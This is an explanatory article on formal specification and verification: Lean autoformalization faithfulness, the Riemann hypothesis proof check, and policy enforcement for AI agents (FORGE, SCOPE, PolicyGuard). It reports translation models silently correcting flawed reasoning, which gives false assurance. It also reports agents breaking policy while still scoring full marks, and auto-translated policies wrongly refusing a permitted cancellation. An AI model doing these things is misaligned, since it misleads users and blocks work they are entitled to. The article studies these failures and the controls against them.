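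If the programmer types `n >= m` instead of `n <= m`, however, the specification describes the *smallest* number. Exactly one number still fits, so every proof succeeds and the user gets a verified program that does the wrong thing. Djinnlang would also accept either of two readings of "duplicates", whichever the user meant, because "keep one copy of each number, in the original order" and "remove every number that repeats, keeping the original order" each determine a single result.

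The requirement also forces decisions that the user may not care about. Djinnlang would reject the repaired specification for shared elements until somebody chose an order. Programmers can describe a loose relationship separately, such as "some rearrangement of this list", but they must remove the looseness before the result becomes a working function. Henniger and colleagues accept this drawback because the requirement prevents an unsupervised model from influencing what the program outputs. They suggest allowing some freedom later, such as in the wording of error messages.

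To catch precise mistakes, they recommend that programmers state the same thing in several ways. Their example is a function that turns a number into text one digit at a time, using the remainder after division by 10. If the programmer types 100 instead of 10, each position still has one definite value, so the proof of a single answer would not catch the mistake. But their specification also has a redundant line requiring every character to be no higher than "9". With the 100, no output can satisfy both lines, so the compiler rejects the specification.

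This works for typing mistakes but is less likely to help with a misunderstanding, because someone who believes that "late" refers to the date the money arrived will probably say so both times.

Henniger and colleagues wrote a specification of about 4,000 lines for Djinnlang's compiler, in Djinnlang itself. GPT-6 Astra then implemented the compiler and proved all 2,106 required statements, at an estimated cost of $1,950. While drafting the specification, Henniger and colleagues found four mistakes in it by trying to prove these statements. Failed proofs would not reveal places where the specification was precise but wrong, and they don't report how many of those remained.

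They also had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 implement three smaller programs: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a simple programming language. Both models completed every proof, but the programs ran at very different speeds. On hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimized version took 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 48. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor, also fully verified, ran out of stack memory and crashed on all three of its test workloads. The specification defined what the compressed file should contain but didn't limit the resources the program could use to produce it.

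### Proving that a program won't crash

Anthropic and Theorem chose a much narrower property. For the 123 open-source libraries mentioned earlier, Claude proved that programs would finish normally but did not try to prove that their results were correct. Those proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

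Much of the specification already existed in fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, and each test identifies which function to call and how to pass it data. Claude turned each test into a mathematical specification that covers every input under 64 MB, instead of only the inputs that can be tested in the time available.

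A full specification of an image decoder would have to define the correct picture for every possible file, but proving that the decoder won't crash doesn't require that definition.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. They concern the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. The proof checker Rocq confirmed them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had escaped detection for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, as РБК-Украина reported. A fuzz test would be unlikely to try such an input.

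But a decoder that turned every picture black would satisfy the same specification, as long as it didn't crash. The proofs also cover only functions that already had a fuzz test, in single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. If a real machine differs from the model, the guarantee may not hold.

Developers can extend this kind of guarantee by adding assertions. If a fuzz test compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, then proving that no assertion fails also proves that the compression is lossless. That property is much more useful, and it still doesn't require a full specification of the compressed format. But someone has to think of the assertion, and many programs have no such convenient test of their output.

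Theorem uses a related approach in *lf-lean*, a project that translates material from Rocq into Lean. People define once what a correct translation is, and software applies that definition to each new case. This works because the Rocq original already fixes the intended meaning. People review only the one definition instead of a separate specification for every translation, but an error in it would affect every translation.

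Other kinds of software have no original to compare with. Like Kleppmann, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the specification becomes the hard part as proofs become easier to produce. They have a commercial interest in this view because their company sells verification, but an experiment by Anthropic supports it.

The experiment concerned logic bugs, where a program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code for 21 known bugs, sometimes with the broken rule and sometimes without. They tried several methods, including a review of the code and an informal proof that the code was correct:

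| Method | Bugs found with the rule | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 | 8 |
| Code review | 20 | 11 |

Some of this difference comes from the rule acting as a hint. Each bug breaks a particular rule, so anyone who knows the rule also knows roughly where to look. A company checking its own software would have to state many rules, most of which the code already follows.

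Models are getting better at working out the rules for themselves. When reviewing code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs that became public before 2025. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

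## How can a formal mathematical statement be checked against its meaning?

To find out whether a formal theorem matches what a mathematician meant, someone has to examine the statement, and even a finished proof helps little. Tests can often expose a bad program specification because people can compare the program's outputs with what they wanted, but a theorem has no outputs to compare.

Lean checks proofs with a small piece of software called the kernel, which starts from a few logical axioms and confirms that every step follows. The kernel could have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. A proof that several kernels accept is almost certainly valid. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement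 means what was intended, so it also accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### One theorem and two faulty versions

In Lean, the extreme value theorem from Mohammad and Sheikh's example looks like this:

```lean
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first two lines state the assumptions that K is compact (closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 including both endpoints) and nonempty, and that f is continuous on K. The last line states the conclusion that f reaches its maximum at some x in K.

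Deleting `(hne : K.Nonempty)` makes the theorem false, because the empty set is compact and contains no x at all. Swapping the two halves of the conclusion does something worse:

```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

This is the trivial version, in which x can simply be y, and its proof fits on one line:

```lean
fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

All three versions compile. The version with the missing assumption is false, so attempts to prove it will keep failing, and repeated failure is a warning. The swapped version gives no such warning because the kernel accepts its proof, and somebody could later cite it as the extreme value theorem.

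Semantic drift is a change of meaning during translation. In a pilot study of one translation system, Mohammad and Sheikh found it in 19% of the formal statements on graduate-level analysis.

### Checks that need only the sentence and the statement

To compare methods of finding drift, Mohammad and Sheikh took correct Lean statements from six areas of mathematics and damaged many of them by fixed rules. These are the percentages of damaged statements that each method caught, with false alarms on at most about 3% of the good ones:

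| Method | All errors | Swapped quantifiers | Dropped assumption | Changed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type checking | 11 | 7 | 5 | 31 |
| Trying to prove the statement | 41 | 46 | 62 | 18 |
| Back-translation | 59 | 66 | 61 | 40 |
| Model judge | 63 | 74 | 67 | 42 |
| Probing by consequences | 90 | 94 | 93 | 66 |

Type checking confirms, for example, that `f y ≤ f x` compares two real numbers. It sometimes detects when a translation turns a real number into a whole number, because the type of the altered expression may no longer match the rest of the statement. It almost never detects a dropped assumption, because the types in the remaining statement still match.

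Trying to prove the statement works best for catching dropped assumptions, which often make a theorem false. But a prover also fails on true theorems that are too hard for it, and it can prove trivial ones even when they don't capture the intended meaning.

A model judge is a language model that reads the sentence and the formal statement and decides whether they match. Its accuracy depends heavily on the material. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 200 formal statements and definitions based on graduate textbooks. The smaller version of CriticLean, a model trained for this job, scored 84% on an earlier benchmark but only 56% on the graduate theorems, exercises and examples. The larger version fell from 86% to 75%. With a prompt that included examples from the same collection of textbooks, GPT-5.2 scored 80% on the graduate theorems, exercises and examples, and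 86% on the definitions.

Back-translation turns the formal statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original sentence, so someone who cannot read Lean can help check it. However, English often omits the detail that is wrong. "If 3 to the power x equals 5" reads the same whether x is a real number or a whole number, which may be why back-translation caught only 40% of changed types. A model may also give the usual wording of a famous theorem because the assumptions match, even though the Lean code has its quantifiers in the wrong order.

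### Comparing with a trusted formal version

If an expert has already formalized the theorem, software can instead compare the new formal statement with the expert's. One test for this is BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence). Two expressions are definitionally equivalent if Lean can reduce them to the same expression by unfolding their definitions. For instance, `f x ≥ f y` is another way to write `f y ≤ f x`. BEq also allows a limited set of proof steps, and requires that each statement be derived from the other.

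The limits are meant to stop a prover from proving one statement from scratch without using the other. In the example above, the correct theorem implies the swapped version in a couple of steps. The other direction requires a proof of the extreme value theorem itself, which should take more than a short list of simple steps. But the theorem is already in Mathlib, so a proof command that searches the library could find it immediately, without using the swapped version.

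BEq also inherits any mistake in the expert's version. Feng and colleagues give an example from ProofNet, a widely used collection of undergraduate theorems with human-written Lean statements. One exercise comes from a textbook in which vector spaces may use either real or complex numbers, but the ProofNet version covers only the complex case. Experts who audited the collection for a corrected edition, ProofNet-Verified, judged that version unfaithful and replaced it. Until then, BEq would have rejected a translation that covered both cases and accepted one that repeated the omission.

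The exercise does not specify which numbers to use. The book explains its convention elsewhere, so a reviewer who compared only the exercise and the Lean code could easily approve the faulty version.

### Probing a statement by its consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh's own method, which they presented in June 2026, has the highest scores in the table. It caught 89.6% of drifted statements with 3.0% false alarms, while the model judge caught 63.3%. The method doesn't need an expert's version of the statement because it tests the statement by what follows from it.

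To test a formal translation of a mathematical sentence, software first damages the sentence in a known way, and a model then looks for claims that follow from one version but not the other. For example, the software might drop the word "closed" from "a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous on that interval", where uniform continuity is a stronger form of continuity. The damaged sentence implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 without its end points, which is false. In one case, testing this claim exposed a translation that had lost the word "closed".

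Lean has 30 seconds per probe to determine whether the candidate implies it. The full method also tests which statements imply the candidate, because a candidate that is too strong still has all the right consequences. The score is the weighted share of probes that give the expected result. The system accepts candidates that score 0.93 or above, rejects those below 0.78, and requests human review for the rest. With 32 equally weighted probes, a candidate would be accepted with up to two unexpected results and rejected with eight or more.

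The method has trouble with theorems for the same reason that provable equivalence is too coarse for them. Any two proven theorems are equivalent, so they have the same consequences and follow from the same statements, whatever they are about. With a perfect prover, the swapped version of the extreme value theorem would give the same result as the correct one on every probe. The guarantee that enough probes will expose an error doesn't apply here, because it assumes that at least some probes can expose it.

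The method caught 94% of swapped quantifiers because many swaps make a theorem false, and probing works well on false statements. Both successful cases that the paper describes in detail are of this kind. The prover's weakness may also help. It might derive a consequence quickly from the correct theorem but run out of time when deriving it from the trivial one, and the scoring formula would count that as a mismatch. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to improve their method, since 63% of its false alarms on real translations came from unfinished proofs. A stronger prover would probably reduce those false alarms, but it would also let through more statements that are true but irrelevant. The paper breaks down its results by type of error, not by whether the damaged statement was still true, so the size of this problem is unclear.

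In one of the paper's own examples, a translation also passed every probe even though it turned a true theorem into a false one. The original theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. Roughly, if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh treat this as a harmless difference of convention that a separate test can flag, but the monoid version is false. Adding two natural numbers is a structure-preserving map between monoids, and only 0 + 0 gives 0, yet 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 both give 3.

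This is a workshop paper, and its figures should be read with care. In the abstract, 41.2% is the share of errors caught by type checking, but in the results it is the share caught by attempted proof. The benchmark also favours the method, because the probes target the same kinds of mechanical damage that the benchmark contains. A fairer test used 384 translations produced by a model and labelled by two experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, probing scored 0.77 against the experts and a model judge scored 0.58. The experts scored 0.81 against each other. Probing seems to help, particularly for choosing which statements an expert should read first, which is how Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using it.

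### When the translation corrects a mistake

A formal statement can also be unfaithful by correcting an error in the original. If someone checks a chain of reasoning by translating each step into Lean, the translation of a wrong step should also be wrong, or the check will miss the mistake.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, define two failures. Error induction turns a true input into a false formal statement. Silent correction turns a false input into a true one. In one of their examples, a step relies on the equation 3^x = 5 and contains the number 45, which the researchers changed to 51 to make the step wrong. A translation model called Kimina then declared x to be a natural number, although it had used a real number for the correct step. A simplified statement of the same kind looks like this:

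```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

The conclusion should be 45, since 3^x is assumed to be 5 and 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. If x were a real number, Lean could refute the statement. But the statement makes x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Because the assumption never holds, any conclusion follows from it, so the statement is true and a prover can prove it.

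Cornish and colleagues collected 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked correct and had a language model introduce a subtle mistake into each. Three other models judged that 97.8% of the changes had the intended effect, and human reviewers mostly agreed on a sample. Eight systems translated both versions of every step, and a prover then tried to prove each translation and its negation. Refuting the translation of a correct step indicates that the system introduced an error (error induction), while proving the translation of an altered step indicates that the system fixed the mistake (silent correction).

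They combine these failures into one minimum rate of unfaithfulness:

U = ½ × (refuted share of correct steps) + ½ × (proven share of damaged steps) + (share of all steps with no valid translation)

With invented figures of 4%, 30% and 10%, U would be 2 + 15 + 10 = 27%. Apart from the few damaged steps that were still correct, the true rate can only be higher, because a weak prover misses failures and some bad translations keep the right truth value. For example, a system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every incorrect one as 0 = 1 would score perfectly, although its output would contain none of the original mathematics.

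All four models trained specifically to translate into Lean often silently corrected mistakes. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but also the most likely to correct wrong ones on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models did this less often. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower overall failure rates than Goedel on every set. Cornish and colleagues think the silent corrections are a side effect of training models to produce statements that Lean can prove. That is plausible, but the specialised models were also much smaller, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

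The result did not depend much on how the mistakes were made. When simple rules changed numbers and signs instead, the ranking of the specialised models stayed the same. The share Goedel proved rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder problems, perhaps because cruder mistakes are easier to spot and repair. The rules also occasionally left a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which may explain some of the rise.

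Someone who wants to prove a theorem may welcome a silent correction, but it gives false assurance to someone who wants to know whether their own reasoning is right. FaithformBench can measure how often a system makes such corrections, but it can't check a single new translation, because it requires knowing beforehand whether the original was true.

### Finding every error in a statement

To repair a translation, a reviewer needs to know which part is wrong. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues introduced FaithAlign, a set of 460 theorems and definitions with their Lean versions and surrounding context. Experts linked each phrase of the original to the matching code and labelled each link as faithful or unfaithful. They also marked conditions that appeared in the original or the code but not in both. Feng and colleagues then tested eight models on the same task.

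The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was good at judging whether an item was faithful overall. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful items, was 93.1%. But it found every error in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors. Its F1 score for locating errors, which combines the share of real errors it found with the share of its reported errors that were real, was 47.8%.

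On items with two errors, Astra found exactly one 68% of the time. If each error had the same independent chance of detection, the figure would have been 48%. A system that asks a model for the error and fixes only what it reports will therefore often leave a second error uncorrected. Asking again may not help much, since on average the models missed nearly two-thirds of the errors in all three attempts. Most of the missed errors were in material that the model had never linked to its counterpart. When an error involved the surrounding context, the models failed to make this link about three-quarters of the time.

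The strict scoring penalizes models for marking too much text. The experts also disagreed somewhat. After a second expert reviewed each item, the final labels overlapped with the first version by 81.9%. So the models' low scores partly reflect how hard it is to draw exact boundaries around a mathematical phrase.

A second experiment removed the context. In 85 of its 146 items, this left the statement with at least two reasonable readings, one that matched the Lean code and one that didn't, so the correct answer was that faithfulness couldn't be determined. Astra gave that answer 28.2% of the time, and called 46.3% of the items unfaithful and 25.5% faithful. When Feng and colleagues supplied the context for each reading in turn, Astra judged both correctly for 96.9% of the items. It could evaluate either reading, but without the context it usually assumed one instead of reporting the ambiguity.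 Similarly, when a request is underspecified, a judge's confident verdict may rest on an assumption that the user never made.

### From school problems to graduate textbooks

*MathAtlas*, from May 2026, tests translation into formal statements with about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. For theorems, exercises and examples, the best system produced a statement that compiled and passed a check of its meaning 9.8% of the time. The best result for definitions was 16.7%. On about 700 items that depended on the longest chains of earlier concepts, the best score was 2.6%.

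A system's compile rate was a poor guide to how often its statements were correct. Kimina's statements compiled most often, at 27.3%, but only 2.3% of its output both compiled and kept the meaning, among the lowest rates of the systems compared.

The translators were relatively small open models, and stronger ones would probably score higher. The exact percentages are also uncertain because Patel and colleagues used the larger CriticLean model as the judge, and it had agreed with human labels on only 75% of theorems, exercises and examples and 80% of definitions. However, the gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share judged correct is too large to come from the judge's errors alone.

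Definitions are a particular difficulty because theorems depend on them. A formal statement about principal ideal rings can be correct only if the formal definition of a principal ideal ring is correct, and that definition uses others in turn. In *MathAtlas*, the longest chain of dependencies beneath an item averages 30 steps. The models correctly formalized 27.9% of the definitions that appeared to exist in Mathlib already, compared with 16.8% of the rest. They may have seen Mathlib during training, and the concepts in Mathlib also tend to be more basic. Adding the previous 500 tokens of the textbook as context slightly lowered the best definition score, from 16.7% to 15.2%.

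### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody could read all 17 million lines of Lean in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities could still certify it within a day, because the statement was short, public and older than the proof. Mathlib's version amounts to the following:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
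  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. The definition expresses the claim that wherever the function is zero, except at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is ½.

A contributor added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to mathlib "just for fun", according to the library's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. Every condition in this short definition matters. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so mathlib assigns an arbitrary one there. If that value were 0 and the definition lacked the condition `s ≠ 1`, s = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and anyone could "disprove" the hypothesis in a few lines.

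Reading the definition is not enough, because `riemannZeta` could itself mean the wrong thing. But the same contribution to Mathlib proved two facts about it. The function is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1, and when the real part of s is greater than 1, it equals the familiar sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Only one function has both properties away from s = 1, so a mathematician can confirm that Mathlib has the right function without following the library's construction. This resembles probing by consequences, but here experts chose the consequences, which completely determine the function.

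The reviewers still had to confirm that Alpöge's library proved the statement in this definition and not something else with the same name. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the reviewers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche, then checked whether the theorem in Alpöge's library had exactly the same statement. This avoided the loopholes in provable equivalence.

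Comparator takes a "challenge" file with the theorem statement and a "solution" file with the proof, according to its page on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages. It also takes a list of permitted axioms, since a proof could otherwise just assume the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* points out that people can easily inspect the theorem in the challenge file. Comparator runs the solution in isolation because a malicious solution might otherwise alter the challenge.

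Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also found that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed the meaning of `riemannZeta`. Several kernels accepted the proof. According to Mint, two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, and reviewers ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no executable code.

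After these checks, people had to read only a few lines and the definitions behind them. The extension to Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family that includes the zeta function, needed a little more reading. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the extension's statements are in a short file that Alpöge supplied with the proof. Reviewers could not rely on Mathlib having published those statements in advance, but they could read them without opening the other 175,185 supporting files.

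Very few requests to an AI system have a meaning as well established as that of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had discussed the hypothesis since 1859 and agreed on what it said long before anyone wrote it in Lean. They had also used the zeta function in many other theorems, which would have revealed a bad definition. When the accounts employee asks for a list of late payments, the request may be new, its terms may be specific to that company, and the employee may need the answer within the hour. The employee could first write an exact definition of "late", but someone able to do that would hardly need the system to interpret the request. If the model writes the definition instead and gets it wrong, Ali will get a reminder for a bill he paid a day early, even if a tool like Comparator confirms that the program uses the definition exactly.

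## Can written rules become enforceable policies without losing their meaning?

A written policy lets an organisation settle many questions of meaning before anyone makes a request. An airline might list when staff may cancel a booking, and a company might list the contract terms it won't accept. If software enforces a formal version of the policy, a mistake in translating a rule affects every case the rule covers.

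### Coverage and faithfulness

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a program that checks each action an agent attempts before the action takes effect. It reads policies in Datalog, a logic language that researchers first developed for querying databases. A typical rule looks like this:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
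```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and each comma means "and". FORGE blocks action `a` if `a` sends information outside the organisation, depends on untrusted text and carries sensitive data. FORGE prevents every action that the Datalog forbids, as long as it intercepts all relevant actions and records events accurately. This doesn't guarantee that the Datalog matches the written policy.

Palumbo and colleagues divide that problem into two obligations. Coverage means every requirement in the written policy has at least one rule. Faithfulness means every rule has a requirement that justifies it. In a policy made of prohibitions, a missing rule makes the Datalog incomplete and too permissive, while an unjustified rule makes it unsound and too restrictive.

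FORGE's evaluation used customer-service policies for an airline and a retailer, both of which require the agent to make one tool call at a time. The Datalog versions leave a small gap in coverage because they have no rule for this. With FORGE running, agents still made several calls at once in about a third of the airline turns that used tools and a fifth of the retail ones.

### One refund rule, step by step

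Someone who knows Datalog can write the rules by hand. Palumbo and colleagues also built a process that uses a language model to translate the policy into Datalog, and they tested it on the airline's rules. I illustrate the steps with a simpler rule from the retailer, which requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile. The clause number and the Datalog in this example are invented.

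The model starts by splitting the policy into numbered clauses with one requirement each. Suppose the refund rule becomes clause 12. The model then writes Datalog and labels it with the clause it came from:

```
// clause 12
RefundOk(a) :- RefundTo(a, m), OriginalPayment(a, m).
RefundOk(a) :- RefundTo(a, m), ProfileGiftCard(a, m).
Deny(a)     :- IsRefund(a), not RefundOk(a).
```

The process checks that every clause has a rule and every rule has a clause. This would catch the model leaving out clause 12 altogether, but it would not catch the model leaving out only the line about gift cards, because clause 12 would still have rules.

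Back-translation is more likely to catch the missing line. A model describes the Datalog in English without seeing the clause, because it might otherwise read the intended meaning into a faulty rule. If it writes "block any refund that does not go to the original payment method", comparing this with clause 12 shows that the gift card is missing.

The process also checks the rules' assumptions about the retailer's software against recorded runs. If the software and the rule use different names for gift cards, the gift-card line will never match anything, and no error message will appear.

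Finally, the process compares the Datalog's decisions with those of a model judge. It records an agent working without enforcement and finds each point where FORGE would have made a decision. The judge reads the written policy and the conversation up to that point, then decides whether the action complies. The model revises its Datalog until the two agree on every recorded decision, except where the judge turns out to be wrong.

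If no customer in the recordings wanted a refund on a gift card, the version without the gift-card line would agree with the judge every time. Agreement could also hide an ambiguity in the policy. A customer who paid half by card and half by voucher has no single "original payment method", but the judge and the translator may resolve this the same way because they are the same underlying model. Palumbo and colleagues therefore caution that agreement shows only that the Datalog is consistent with the model's own reading of the policy on the recorded runs.

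### Refusing a legitimate cancellation

Palumbo and colleagues ran the process five times on the airline policy, using recordings of ten tasks. They then tested each translation on three other tasks, with five attempts at each. A handwritten policy succeeded in all 15 attempts. The translations succeeded in 14, 15, 15, 13 and 10, although each had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision.

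Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the translated policies blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. A customer may cancel if the booking is in business class, if it is less than 24 hours old, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the customer has insurance and a covered reason such as illness. The translations' main mistake was requiring a covered reason for every cancellation, instead of only for those that rely on insurance.

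The recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge labelled all three as violations. A rule that refused every cancellation would therefore have matched the judge's labels in all three cases.

Three tasks are very few, and even the perfect scores don't establish that a translation covers the whole policy, because the benchmark mostly grades the outcome of a task and doesn't check every rule along the way. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents broke the policy by looking up products before the customer had logged in, and 13 of those trials still got full marks.

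The handwritten policy also allows some changes it shouldn't. It requires the customer to confirm before the agent changes a reservation, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation and for any reservation. A customer who has agreed to change one flight would therefore count as having agreed to cancel another. Some translations were too strict instead, requiring the confirmation to be in the customer's latest message.

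Enforcement can still help agents complete tasks. Across three models, FORGE raised the share of airline tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because a blocked agent gets an explanation and can try again. The share of retail tasks completed rose by only about one percentage point.

### Leaving the vague words to a model

Some conditions are hard to express in Datalog. In one demonstration of FORGE, a manager's agent asks an employee's personal agent when the employee is free, and the reply may not reveal why the employee is busy. Datalog can't determine whether a reply gives a reason, so the rule calls a language model to read it. FORGE blocked the first reply, which mentioned doctor's appointments, and the second gave only the times.

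Two other systems apply this division of labour to whole policies. A model judges the vague terms, while ordinary software counts, compares and combines the answers. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system that turns a policy into a Python program, which asks a small, cheap model narrow questions. One of its policies requires coaching messages in a fitness app to be a single sentence of under 18 words, free of judgmental language. The program counts the words itself and asks the model whether the language is judgmental.

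The exact parts of such a program can contain interpretations too. One version treats any message with a semicolon as more than one sentence, so it would reject "Lower your heels slowly; keep your back straight."

A strong model invents and labels test cases to find places where the program departs from the policy. A "teacher" model then labels each case without seeing the first label, and the case is useful for training only if the two labels match. In one case, the policy requires a support agent to pass a customer to a human after the same unresolved request has come up three times. A message doesn't count toward the three if it adds new information that changes the situation.

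In this case, a customer asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived. The customer asks again after reporting that the tracking page lists it as delivered and signed for, and a third time after checking with everyone at the address. The program counted three requests, but the teacher counted two because the second message had changed the issue from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery.

Mazza and Levi treat the teacher's answer as correct, but the customer, who had asked for the same refund three times, might reasonably disagree. The answer also has less independent support than it seems to, because Claude Opus 4.8 both invented the cases and acted as the teacher. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy.

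Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, apply a similar method to non-disclosure agreements, using a company's internal guidelines. One rule flags definitions of confidential information that are too broad. With the names simplified, its formula is:

(written ∧ ¬marked) ∨ (spoken ∧ ¬confirmed) ∨ waived

The symbols mean "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "or" (∨). The rule flags a contract that protects written information without requiring anyone to mark it as confidential, or spoken information without requiring written confirmation. It also flags a contract that waives marking altogether. A model answers five yes-or-no questions about the contract and cites its evidence, and a solver then computes the result.

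The part about waivers wasn't in the original rule. PolicyGuard added it in a step that rewrites each rule to capture its purpose as well as its wording. A lawyer would probably welcome the addition, but on a strict view of faithfulness it doesn't correspond to any stated requirement. Someone at the company has to decide whether the software should enforce the guideline's wording or its purpose.

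| | SCOPE | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | Four tasks, including support chats and agents' plans | 95 guidelines applied to five contracts |
| Average score when one model applies the policy directly | 53% | 76% |
| Average score of the compiled policy | 83% | 93% |
| Answers that changed when repeated | 5–7% over five runs | 3% over ten runs |

SCOPE's improvement is large partly because the model in these tests, GPT-5.4 nano, is weak. GPT-5.5 averaged about 89% when it applied the same policies directly with extensive reasoning. Cost and stability are stronger reasons to compile policies. Running a compiled program on an inexpensive model cost 9 to 47 times less than using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stability test used one of the four tasks and two larger open models. In that test, GPT-5.5 changed 37% of its answers and Gemini changed 26%.

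A system that called every contract term compliant would have scored 86.5%, compared with PolicyGuard's 93%. A better measure is the F1 score for finding violations, which counts both misses and false alarms. PolicyGuard's F1 score was 73.7%, while the best ordinary prompt scored 42.9%. In a separate comparison, nearly half of the gain in accuracy came from giving the model a more explicit version of the rule, without any formal logic.

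Depending on the contract, between 16% and 52% of PolicyGuard's flags were false alarms, which may be partly because of how its rules are tested. For each rule, Malik and colleagues rewrote a compliant passage to break the rule and checked that the rule flagged it. This test catches rules that miss violations, but a rule that flagged every contract would pass. The airline recordings had the same weakness, because they contained no cancellation that the policy should have allowed.

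Both systems make the final verdict less uncertain by moving the uncertainty into the narrow questions. PolicyGuard's question for one rule was whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", a timing condition the company had never intended. Experts could correct that question without changing the formula, but until they noticed the error, a very stable system would have given the same wrong answer every time.

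### Translating the same answer several times

Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, November 2025) first described the service, and a conference version followed in 2026 (An, Bayless and colleagues). It turns the policy into logical rules in advance, and experts can correct them. Language models then translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver determines whether the conclusion follows from the rules.

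An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges a $50 fee, or 75% of that in the low season. People over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the park fee in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of credit, but the 40% discount then falls to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough.

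Without credits, the visit costs $35.75. With $15 of credit, the fee is $38.13, but buying the credits and paying the rest in cash costs the visitor only $32.13, or $35.34 with tax. Using credits therefore saves 41 cents. The chatbot's answer was wrong, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted it.

This result depends on reading "final expense" as the money the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the whole admission fee instead, the visit with credits would cost $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver's arithmetic is correct on either reading, but only the park can say which it meant.

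To reduce mistakes in translating the chatbot's answers, the service uses three language models and compares their translations with a solver. The comparison concerns meaning, so differently worded formulas can agree. By default, all three must agree before the service approves an answer. An and colleagues measured the effect on 1,131 answers that followed from a policy and 558 that didn't:

| Method | Valid answers approved | Invalid answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
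|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
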